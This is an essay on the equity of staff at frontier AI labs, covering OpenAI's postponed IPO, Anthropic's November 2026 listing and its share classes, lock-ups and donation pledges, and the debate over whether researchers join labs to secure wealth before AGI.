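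In September Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO and gave a different reason for waiting. He told Fortune that, "given everything happening with safety", this was an "ill-advised moment" to go public. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI companies were acting irresponsibly. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, thought the fears were valid but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than the company's present concerns. The timing supports her doubt, because the June report and Friar's remarks had both pointed to 2027 before Coxon resigned. Safety may have ruled out an early listing, but it can hardly have been the original reason to wait.

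Brockman said on 4 November that he expected OpenAI to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). At the start of December, the company still had not announced a listing date.

Each postponement extends the period in which OpenAI controls when employees can sell. It also makes their choice in August look harder in hindsight. Someone who kept their shares then, hoping to sell at a $1 trillion valuation, stood to gain about 17 per cent, but would have to wait until 2027 and then probably until a lock-up ended. If OpenAI were worth $700 billion by the time they could sell, they would have lost 18 per cent.

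## Anthropic: from private share sales to a stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI's staff were still waiting for a listing date. In 2025, when Meta was trying to hire researchers from both labs, Anthropic refused to match its individual offers. The value of Anthropic employees' equity then rose so quickly that several hundred of them held as much, on paper, as Meta had offered the recruits it wanted most.

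### Why Anthropic would not match Meta's offers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 that the company assigns each candidate a level and does not negotiate over it, so that people at the same level get the same terms. He had told staff on Slack that Anthropic would not give up this principle to respond to Meta's offers individually. He said that a person should not earn ten times as much as an equally talented colleague because Mark Zuckerberg happened to hit their name with a dart. He thought Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, and that money could not buy it. He also thought the offers could really hurt a lab only if it panicked and started treating its own people unfairly.

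Anthropic could hardly have afforded to match such offers. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, slightly less than Meta's profit for 2024. Matching a $100 million offer for each of 50 researchers would have cost $5 billion, or about 8 per cent of Anthropic's value. Amodei may have been sincere in his argument, but he would have needed a reason for not matching the offers even if he wasn't.

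The policy did not lead to an exodus to Meta. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic tries to recruit people who care more about the work than the money. Its staff may therefore have been unusually hard to tempt.

### A tender offer with too few sellers

Anthropic's first organised sale for staff was small. The Information reported in 2025 that the company would buy back up to $2 million of shares from each person who had worked there for at least two years, at a $61.5 billion valuation.

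A far larger tender offer, which ran from February to April 2026, valued the company at $350 billion. Investors had $6 billion ready, according to press reports, but staff kept so many of their shares that the buyers could not spend it all.

The amount Anthropic's staff sold is uncertain. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion. OpenAI's three sales up to then came to about $9.1 billion, which would leave $4.9 billion for Anthropic. If the total omits OpenAI's smaller sale of mid-2025, as many tallies do, Anthropic's part rises to $5.9 billion. Or the $14 billion may simply include the full $6 billion on offer.

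Those who kept their shares did very well. On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, almost three times the valuation in the tender. By July private trades implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but almost nobody would sell, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Shares sold for $1 million in the tender would have been worth about $4.3 million at the listing seven months later, before allowing for dilution.

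Keeping shares is weak evidence of loyalty, though, because a researcher who planned to resign the next week would also have kept her vested shares if she expected the price to quadruple. Staff who declined to sell were confident in Anthropic's share price, and perhaps did not need the cash.

### How much the staff own

The listing itself gave employees little money, but it gave most of them a public market in which they could begin to sell their shares. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, and suppliers such as Google and Nvidia bought more in a private sale alongside it. The two sales raised nearly $120 billion, of which existing shareholders received only about $2 billion and the company received the rest, before fees, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

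Fore reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million each. If that estimate includes the seven co-founders, who own about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion in total, the other employees have about $93 billion, an average of less than $18 million each.

The $232 billion almost certainly excludes the founders, judging by the lock-up rules. MarketWatch found in the prospectus that people other than founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. Fore puts the limit at 10 per cent of each person's stock, so non-founders would hold about 3.15 billion shares, worth $261 billion at $83 each. This is more than $232 billion because the prospectus figure also covers former employees, consultants and outside directors. If non-founders held only $93 billion, the 315 million shares would be 28 per cent of their holdings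 instead of 10. If the limit applies only to vested stock, their total is higher than $261 billion.

Some of the employees' equity probably has not vested. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, but only about 13.4 billion existed after the offering. Much of the difference must be options, stock units and other claims that have not yet become shares. An employee who resigned on the day of the listing would have left with less than her part of the headline figure.

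Individual holdings also vary widely around the average. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, according to the CNBC report that Fore cites, and CNBC expected the listing to create thousands of multimillionaires. Other press reports put the number of people above $100 million at 600. Both counts can be right, because CNBC's is a minimum and covers only early hires. The count also depends on the share price, since a $100 million stake took about 1.2 million shares at the offer price but only about 900,000 at the opening price.

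If the 400 have $250 million each on average, they would own $100 billion, leaving $132 billion for the other 4,900 employees, or about $27 million each. The typical employee would have less, since many joined in the past year and received their stock at a much higher price.

### What they could sell, and when

Non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their stock on the first day, which was about $4.4 million before tax for someone with the average holding. Together, they could sell 315 million shares, worth $26 billion at the offer price. That was a larger opportunity than OpenAI's employees have had in their four sales combined, which came to about $16 billion. MarketWatch notes that nobody can yet know how many shares Anthropic's staff sold.

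| Date | Shares leaving the lock-up |
|---|---|
| First trading day | Up to 315 million, held by non-founder staff, directors, former staff and consultants |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| Over the following year | Further releases, roughly every two weeks after each set of results |

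The release after the 2026 results matters most to employees. Fore reports that they can then sell another 35 per cent of their stock, which suggests that the four earlier releases are mainly for investors. If the results come out in late winter or spring, a typical employee will have been able to sell 45 per cent of her stock by then.

Unlike vesting, a lock-up doesn't require anyone to stay. A researcher who leaves keeps her vested shares and can sell them on the same dates as her former colleagues, and the first-day release covered former staff on the same terms. Anthropic therefore can't decide which former employees may sell, a power OpenAI once claimed.

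But the wait exposes staff to changes in the share price. At $83 a share, the $232 billion corresponds to about 2.8 billion shares, so each $1 change in the price changes the value of the average employee's stake by about half a million dollars. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30. The average employee's paper wealth fell by about $12 million in those two days, though it was still higher than at the offer price. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) put the company's value at $1.6 trillion at the end of that week.

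The shares then fell below $83 within a week of the listing, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). By 4 December they had recovered to about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to another Fortune article. That is about $120 a share, or $63 million for the average employee.

Michael Kramer, an investor and MarketWatch columnist, expects the releases to weigh on the price, because the number of shares available for trading will more than double by early February and then jump again after the results. He may be wrong, since holders don't have to sell. But employees will all become free to sell more than a third of their stock on the same day, and anyone who sells late could get a worse price.

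### A 2025 grant against a Meta package

Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and the listing, from $61.5 billion to $1.5 trillion. The value of each grant rose by less, because the company kept issuing new shares. The $65 billion it raised in May 2026 alone reduced each existing owner's stake by almost 7 per cent.

The table is based on a hypothetical researcher who joined Anthropic in March 2025 with $4 million of stock vesting monthly over four years. In July 2025 she turned down Meta's offer of a fixed $100 million, also paid monthly over four years. New shares are assumed to have diluted her grant by a quarter, and the table excludes salary, tax and any later grants.

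| | Anthropic grant | Meta package |
|---|---|---|
| Value when she decided, July 2025 | $4 million | $100 million |
| Value at the offer price, November 2026 | $73 million | $100 million |
| Earned by the listing | $30 million | $33 million |
| Could be in cash after the first trading day | $3 million | $33 million |

In July 2025 she seemed to be turning down 25 times as much money as she had. Sixteen months later her grant was worth close to what she had turned down, and a grant originally worth $5.5 million would have matched it. Her grant has since risen further, to about $106 million at the early December price.

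Meta's package would still have been better in one respect, because she could have spent $33 million by November 2026, while at Anthropic she could have sold only about a tenth of her vested stock. A real Meta package would have been less certain than this one, because much of it came in shares tied to performance. She also took a risk that the table does not show. If Anthropic's valuation had only tripled, her grant would have been worth $9 million after the same dilution, and refusing Meta would have cost her about $91 million. Nobody could have known in July 2025 how much the valuation would rise, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether she acted on principle or simply made a good bet.

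Amodei's policy treated researchers equally when they were hired, but changes in the share price also produced the kind of inequality he had objected to. Suppose a second researcher of the same level and ability received an identical $4 million grant at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Before dilution, his stock would have been worth $6.2 million at the listing, while the first researcher's was worth $98 million, almost sixteen times as much. Early recruits accepted more risk, and the company may have given later ones larger grants. But the gap is wider than the tenfold difference that Amodei had called unfair, and it depends only on when each researcher joined.

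### Giving the money away

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity in the company. They own about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At $83 a share, the pledges come to about $112 billion in total, and each founder would keep about $4 billion. The stock is locked up, so the amount that reaches charities will depend on the price when the founders sell or transfer it.

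Many employees have also pledged to donate equity. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that staff had individually promised shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match them. Anthropic's early job advertisements offered to match equity donations three to one, on up to half of an employee's grant. The company later reduced the match for new recruits to one to one, on up to a quarter of the grant.

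The older terms are more generous than the newer ones. An early employee with a grant now worth $40 million could donate $20 million, and a three-to-one match would bring the total for charity to $80 million. Under the newer terms, someone with the same holding would donate $10 million and charities would receive $20 million. For people who already meant to donate, the match made an Anthropic grant worth more than equal pay elsewhere, so it also helped the company recruit them.

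The company has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. They are Class N shares, which share in profits but normally carry no vote, so whoever directs the fund's giving gains no say over Anthropic through it.

The donors still have a stake in the share price. The founders' pledges and the fund together cover about 2.2 billion shares, so a $10 fall in the price would reduce what they could give by roughly $22 billion. Even a researcher who plans to donate everything she owns has a reason to want Anthropic to be worth more.

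### Keeping the votes

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that those leading the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". The listing does much more to help Anthropic's leaders give away their wealth than their power.

Anthropic now has five classes of stock, as set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which a company describes itself to investors before it lists:

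| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff, founders and some investors | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | The founders' joint company (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
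| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote covers ordinary shareholder business and the election of three of the seven directors. The founders control it through Class F. They also own 1.68 billion Class A shares, about 22 per cent of that class, which add almost 11 percentage points and bring their share of the vote to about 61 per cent.

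If the founders give away 80 per cent of their stock, worth $112 billion, and other people end up with it, the founders' share of the vote will fall by about nine points to about 52 per cent, still a majority. Lichtenberg gives an extreme case in which a founder gives away 98 per cent of their shares and keeps the same say over the Class F vote.

This power has limits. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F vote follows the split among Class A shareholders. Class F lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the joint company for 90 days. Class F also can't elect the directors whom the Trust chooses.

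The staff's new wealth is also part of an argument for the arrangement. Under ordinary voting, thousands of employees and many investors would together have decided Anthropic's future, and nearly all of them would have gained from a higher share price. Class F lets the founders accept lower profits without fear of removal by shareholders. They might not do so, however, since each would still have billions of dollars in the company even after their donations.

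### The Trust and the employees' vote

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. They elect four of the seven directors, although one of those four seats needs a further approval, according to Zinner. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They do not manage the company or set its strategy.

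Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic through Class F, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. If he is right, several thousand employees with an average of $44 million in Anthropic stock could help overrule the Trust, the only group that holds none.

The employees' formal power comes from Class E stock. Anthropic gives it to all staff except the founders, and it pays nothing, so selling other shares need not reduce it. It plays no part in the general vote, and the registration statement confines it to "certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) describes these as "specified protections". An earlier report on the company's plans, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026), described the employees' stock as a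 tie-breaker on some corporate issues. These descriptions fit a vote on changes to the company's safeguards, but not a vote on how Anthropic trains its models or when it releases them.

Mowshowitz's reading is wrong about the election of directors. Class T votes fill the Trust's four seats, and Class A, E and F votes ordinarily cannot. Even if the founders and every employee opposed the Trust's choice of director, the Trust could still elect that person, at least to the three seats that need no further approval.

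In practice, the founders may not have needed the employees' help to resist the Trust's majority. The LessWrong user loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. Amodei could therefore have won a divided vote until the Trust filled the seat.

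The reading is much more plausible if overruling the Trust means changing or abolishing its powers. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it described provisions letting a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing contained no such mechanism. It allowed the Trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed. Any way around that requirement would have to be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

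A rule requiring both the founders and the employees to agree would match everything known about Class E. It would explain why staff have a special vote on a few matters and why the press described it as a tie-breaker. It would also keep outside investors from removing the Trust for the sake of profit. Mowshowitz is probably right about this narrower power, but the published descriptions of Class E do not establish it.

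Employees' votes could matter even without Class E. Suppose, for illustration, that changing the Trust's rules required two-thirds of the general vote. The founders' 61 per cent would fall short by about six points, equivalent to the votes of roughly 900 million Class A shares. Non-founder staff may have about three times that many shares, including unvested stock. Their voting power will shrink as they sell, and as the founders donate.

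A vote under Class E would last longer, and it would give staff a legal right to the kind of influence OpenAI's employees exerted in November 2023 by threatening to leave. But staff would still have a financial interest in the result. Although Class E shares carry no claim on profits, an employee might also hold Class A shares worth tens of millions of dollars, which could gain or lose value depending on the vote.

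## Do researchers take these jobs to secure a place before AGI?

The average Anthropic employee now owns stock worth tens of millions of dollars on paper, far more than most people need to live comfortably for the rest of their lives. Some people in the field want that much because they think that, if AGI is close, it may be the last money anyone earns by working.

### The argument for getting in early

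The positional motive rests on three premises. The first is that AGI will arrive within a few years. The second is that work will then pay little, so people's lives will depend mostly on the wealth and influence they already have. The third is that a job at a frontier lab is the best way to get both before AGI arrives. Anyone who accepts all three and can get such a job should take it soon, even if they would rather do something else.

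L Rudolf L (2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent today. Talented people are rare and hard for outsiders to judge, and many care more about their work than their pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had better funding for most of its history, but SpaceX far outperformed it. AI that could do all human work would remove these obstacles, because anyone with enough computing power could copy the best AI researcher as often as they liked. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, while people without money would lose their main leverage, their labour. A family's standing would depend on what its members had done before AGI. One of the essay's examples is a person who matters because an uncle was on the technical staff at OpenAI.

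L Rudolf L did not mean this as career advice, and would be "slightly sad" if a reader gave up an ambitious project to build up savings by working at Anthropic. The author's main concern is that states and companies would no longer need people and so would have less reason to treat them well.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes a fuller economic case. It argues that in the past, the rich could not keep widening their lead just by accumulating machines, because machines needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so extra capital earned less and less while wages rose. Once robots can do the work without people, adding more of them stays useful however many there are, and nearly all income eventually goes to their owners.

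Ownership is much less equal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. The fastest growth may come in private companies, whose shares belong mainly to founders, early employees and large investors. These companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

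Trammell and Patel come close to recommending a lab job. They advise readers who care more about their rank in the future distribution of wealth than about their absolute standard of living to "get into (or start) those private firms with the AI intangibles", take unusually large risks and, if they succeed, save almost everything. They warn that most who follow this advice will go bust. Their remedy for society as a whole is a steep international tax on capital.

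Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, has put the same competition into a formal model. On the day that transformative AI arrives, it takes over all human work, and the income from that work is up for grabs. Each household's share is proportional to its wealth on that day, raised to a power λ (lambda). If only two households existed and one was twice as rich as the other, they would divide the income like this:

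| λ | Poorer household's share | Richer household's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 6% | 94% |

With λ at 1, Maresca finds that competition to be rich when AGI arrives raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without the competition. Everyone consumes less to save more, but nobody ends up relatively richer.

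Maresca assumes that the rich will capture more of AI's income and doesn't model how. The results describe what people would do if they believed this and aren't evidence that it will happen. Maresca also notes that the average household probably doesn't hold these beliefs, since the model's timelines come from forecasters who follow AI closely. Lab researchers resemble the people in the model more than almost anyone else does.

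### What the critics dispute

Workers have received roughly 60 per cent of income for hundreds of years, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Patel's interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that AI could lower this share but thinks it would fall to zero only in a very special case. Either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to grow without limit. Capital could keep growing only if its returns always covered both depreciation and the 3 to 5 per cent a year that savers want for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's chips and models obsolete. Albrecht thinks it quite possible that capital's share could rise from 30 per cent to 70 and then stop.

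That would be a huge change, but work would still have value. If labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 30 while the economy doubled in size, total wages would stay the same. A researcher would wish she owned more shares, but she could still live on her wages.

Trammell has since replied, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model of automation if the automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people do and greatly outnumber them, most income will come from the machines. He and Albrecht disagree less than they seem to, because Trammell is describing the end point and Albrecht the transition. The long-run models are not much help to someone choosing a job in 2026, who needs to know about the next ten or twenty years.

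Scott Alexander argues against the motive more directly in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He expects AI either to kill everyone, which would make shares useless, or to make everyone rich, which would make them unnecessary. He sees only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" in which a few oligarchs keep everything. Even then, he expects them to give away enough that the worst case, he jokes, is owning a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies. He adds that if these are the last years to get rich, they are also the last years to change history, and that it would be a waste to spend them getting rich.

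Alexander's reassurance depends on very rich people staying generous to strangers for a very long time, and one founder's pledge is weak evidence that they will. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) describe a bleaker possibility, in which people with little saved when AGI arrives cannot support themselves unless somebody redistributes the gains.

Others doubt that shareholders would keep anything. *On owning galaxies* argues that it takes a lack of imagination to expect today's property rights to survive an upheaval like AGI. A LessWrong post, *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, accepts that capital will probably matter more after AGI but says its owners could still lose it. Revolutionaries took the French nobles' property by force, but the post's greater concern is that laws and financial structures could grow so complex that human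 owners lose their property by due process.

The argument for taking a lab job to secure a place before AGI therefore holds only if courts still enforce share ownership after AGI and the owners keep most of the gains. That may be a narrow range of outcomes, but a researcher could think it likely, or could see a lab job as an easy precaution against it.

### Why the time left to earn may look short

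In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91 per cent of the lab staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The question was about what AI will be able to do, so the answers are not direct evidence about wages or why anyone took a job.

Researchers can also see AI taking over parts of their own work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. An earlier experiment, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude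 matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. According to the non-profit METR, the length of task that AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours.

Labs pay star researchers to choose what to try next. Epoch AI expects these stars to earn even more in future, but Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers see a narrowing window in which their expertise commands a premium, and worry about losing bargaining power as AI automates more of their work.

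This worry gives them a reason to take the money quickly. Unlike the fear of a fixed social order after AGI, it requires only that pay fall in one well-paid occupation, as it has in many others.

### What researchers say about themselves

The best direct evidence comes from Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco journalist who writes about the people who build AI. She wrote a New York Times essay on Silicon Valley's fear of a "permanent underclass" of everyone who fails to get rich before AGI and so, supposedly, never can. In *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (Sun, 2026), she says the essay drew on interviews with more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists. She also held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs.

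In June 2026, Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi, a host of the podcast from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, that she had asked the researchers what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea. She said most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace huge numbers of jobs within a few years.

When Sun asked why they were building it anyway, the most common answer was the hope that AI could end disease and make everything cheap, which they thought was worth the disruption. Many also believed that somebody would build AGI whatever they did, and that they could make it go better by taking part. Sun thinks that people who reason like this often also want, in her paraphrase, to "make sure that I have a stake in the future".

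She was more definite about young people who were not yet at a lab. She said she had talked to many who had tried to get a job at one, instead of doing something else, because they feared the permanent underclass. A friend in a doctoral programme at Berkeley told her about half the cohort had decided to graduate early to join AI labs, and Sun has seen independent writers and policy advocates do the same. These last examples are weaker evidence of that fear, because people also leave doctoral programmes and badly paid writing jobs for ordinary reasons.

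Sun says the permanent underclass is in many ways "an edgy joke" and that most people don't really believe in it. But jokes let people admit to worries they would be embarrassed to state plainly, and she has heard enough of these worries in private to think they affect where people work. Her sources are anonymous and she doesn't say how many felt this way, so her account shows that the motive exists but not how common it is.

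Axios quotes Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, who said that people with a lot of equity ask her what would happen if their good fortune changed, "more so than you would think". A recruiter told Axios that the motive was partly money and partly "some ego about changing the world". In *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*, the introduction to a podcast episode, the host says ideology and mission matter more than pay to these people because they are already rich.

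No prominent lab researcher seems to have said publicly that they took a job to secure a place before AGI. That proves little, since few people would want to admit that they expect the public to become an underclass and took a job to avoid joining it, but it leaves a gap in the evidence about the highest-paid researchers. What Sun heard fits young people with few savings, to whom a lab job makes an enormous difference. A researcher choosing between $50 million at one lab and $100 million at another is already safe from poverty in nearly any future where property survives, so this motive can only affect that choice if the researcher cares about rank among the very rich.

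### How Anthropic screens applicants

In August 2026, a source told Axios that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was concerned about new people coming for the money instead of the mission. Three weeks later, Axios reported on an interview question that seems designed to identify such people. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result.

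Other applicants remembered a milder question, about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee explained that the company suggests questions to its interviewers but does not fully script them. Two former employees said the question had not always been part of the process, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025. It comes up in the interview on culture and values, which the company's president, Daniela Amodei, says is as old as the company.

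One candidate wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, because they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". If the account is accurate, the question may mainly identify people who know what to say, since hardly anyone would be happy to lose a fortune. Some applicants pay for help with what to say, and Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that private coaching can cost more than $4,000 for jobs such as staff software engineer, with base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000.

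The question also doesn't separate the motives very well. A researcher who joined to make AI safer might be dismayed to see Anthropic quit and leave the field to its rivals. One who joined for influence would lose it, even if she had never cared about the shares. A more revealing test would be whether applicants gave up part of a stock grant for something only a believer would value, such as a larger matching donation to charity. But Anthropic makes standard offers and does not negotiate, so it rarely sees applicants make such a choice.

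Rapid growth has probably changed the mix of people at Anthropic, whatever its interviewers ask. Most of its early employees came from AI safety, and many from effective altruism. The headline of Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) lists effective altruists alongside "IPO hopefuls", meaning staff who hoped to profit from the company's initial public offering, or stock market listing. Former employees and others who know the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. But any fast-growing start-up attracts people who hope to profit from a listing, which is a simpler ambition than securing a place before AGI.

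### What the motive predicts

Researchers' choices could be better evidence of their motives than their words. A researcher who takes a job to secure a place before AGI should prefer equity in a lab that may win the race to AGI over the same amount of cash, dislike waiting years for the equity to vest, and keep it when offered a chance to sell.

#### Equity or cash

The refusals of Meta's offers in 2025 seem to fit the idea that researchers choose jobs to secure a place before AGI, since OpenAI staff who stayed said they thought OpenAI was closest to AGI. But ordinary optimism would lead to the same choice, as an invented example shows. A researcher can take $10 million in cash or a grant of lab equity. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI arrives soon and her lab leads, which would make the equity worth $25 million. Otherwise, she thinks it will be worth $1 million. The equity's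 expected value is $8.2 million, so she should take the cash.

Now suppose she thinks that a dollar will matter three times as much to her after AGI, because she won't be able to earn any more. The equity is then clearly better, scoring 23.2 on her scale against 16 for the cash. That is the positional motive at work. But a colleague who attaches no special value to money after AGI will also choose the equity if he merely puts the chance of success at 40 per cent instead of 30, because he then expects $10.6 million from it. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know what each of them expected the equity to be worth, and nobody has published that for any of the real cases. (Someone who expects AGI to make everything cheap should lean the other way and take the cash, because extra money will matter less to her afterwards.)

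Meta's offers are a poor test of whether researchers want a stake in AGI, because much of what Meta offered was stock, which would have given them a stake too.

Anthropic's listing may provide a better test. Trammell and Patel's advice to join private AI companies depends on outsiders being unable to buy the shares. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares, while OpenAI's are still private. If researchers were joining mainly to get shares they couldn't buy, Anthropic should now lose some of its appeal relative to OpenAI. If they were joining for the size of the grant, the work or the colleagues, the listing should matter much less.

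#### Vesting

In Maresca's model, only the wealth people hold on the day AI arrives counts. A researcher who expects AGI in 30 months should therefore press for faster vesting. She should value an $8 million grant that vests monthly over four years at closer to $5 million, since the last $3 million may come too late.

Labs have moved toward earlier vesting. OpenAI and xAI dropped the one-year cliff, and WIRED reported that Meta offered some recruits stock that vested immediately. But OpenAI said it made the change because recruits feared being dismissed in their first year, and people can have that fear even if they think AGI is decades away. Dropping the cliff also helps only people who leave within the first year. Someone trying to secure a place before AGI would care more about the last two years of the schedule, which OpenAI's change didn't address.

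Andrew Tulloch's refusal of the largest offer only appears to fit the prediction, because slow vesting can hardly be the reason. Meta's package would have taken at least six years to pay out in full, but even if he had expected AGI in 30 months, an even schedule would have paid him more than $400 million of a $1 billion package by then.

#### Keeping shares

Anthropic's staff sold less in the 2026 tender offer than investors were ready to buy, and OpenAI's staff sold about two-thirds of what the company allowed in October 2025. Holding on to shares is consistent with wanting to secure a place before AGI, but also with simply expecting the price to rise. Anthropic was approaching a listing, its share price had already multiplied, and staff could postpone a tax bill by not selling.

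About 75 people at OpenAI sold the maximum of $30 million each. This would be odd for people who thought of shares as their family's place in the world after AGI, unless they put the money into other AI companies. A careful person with this motive would do that, because she can't be sure that her own lab will win. The prediction is therefore hard to refute, since the motive fits both keeping the shares and selling them to buy shares in Nvidia.

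### Why equity attracts optimists

Economists have a simpler explanation for why employees believe in their company's shares, which is that people who doubt the shares work elsewhere. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer (2005) compared companies' option grants to middle managers with the predictions of several theories. They rejected the idea that options make middle managers work harder, since one employee has almost no effect on a large company's share price. The grants better fitted two other explanations, that options help a company keep its staff and that they attract the applicants who are most optimistic about its future.

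The second effect saves the lab money. If it offers a grant worth $1 million at the latest share price, an applicant who expects the shares to triple values the grant at $3 million, while a sceptic who expects them to halve values it at $500,000. If a rival offered $1.5 million in cash, the sceptic would take it, but the optimist would choose the lab's grant, which costs less at current prices.

Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter argue in *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation* (2007) that a company gains from paying optimistic employees in equity only if it can offer something they can't buy for themselves or if the shares are overpriced. Employees who like the shares can usually buy them at the market price, so they have no reason to give up extra pay for them. Bergman and Jenter found that companies did tend to give options widely when their employees were likely to be too optimistic.

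Private AI labs are close to the ideal case. An engineer who was convinced in 2024 that Anthropic would be worth a trillion dollars couldn't simply buy shares through a broker, but she could get a job there. Lab staff would therefore be more hopeful about AI than the public even if none of them had heard of a permanent underclass. This sorting probably explains some of the gap in Anthropic's survey. It also explains much of the behaviour that looks positional, including turning down outside offers and being reluctant to sell shares.

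Sorting and the positional motive can reinforce each other, since people who expect AGI soon are likely both to value lab shares highly and to worry about what comes after. But sorting requires only that applicants disagree about what the shares are worth, which they obviously do, so it is the safer explanation when either could account for the same choice.

### The other reasons for joining

Many researchers would have reasons to join a frontier lab even if AGI were a century away. Top researchers told Axios that they also want plenty of computing power, a say in what their lab builds and room to follow their own technical ideas. Only a few labs can offer enough computing power for frontier research. Colleagues matter too, as when staff followed Mira Murati out of OpenAI.

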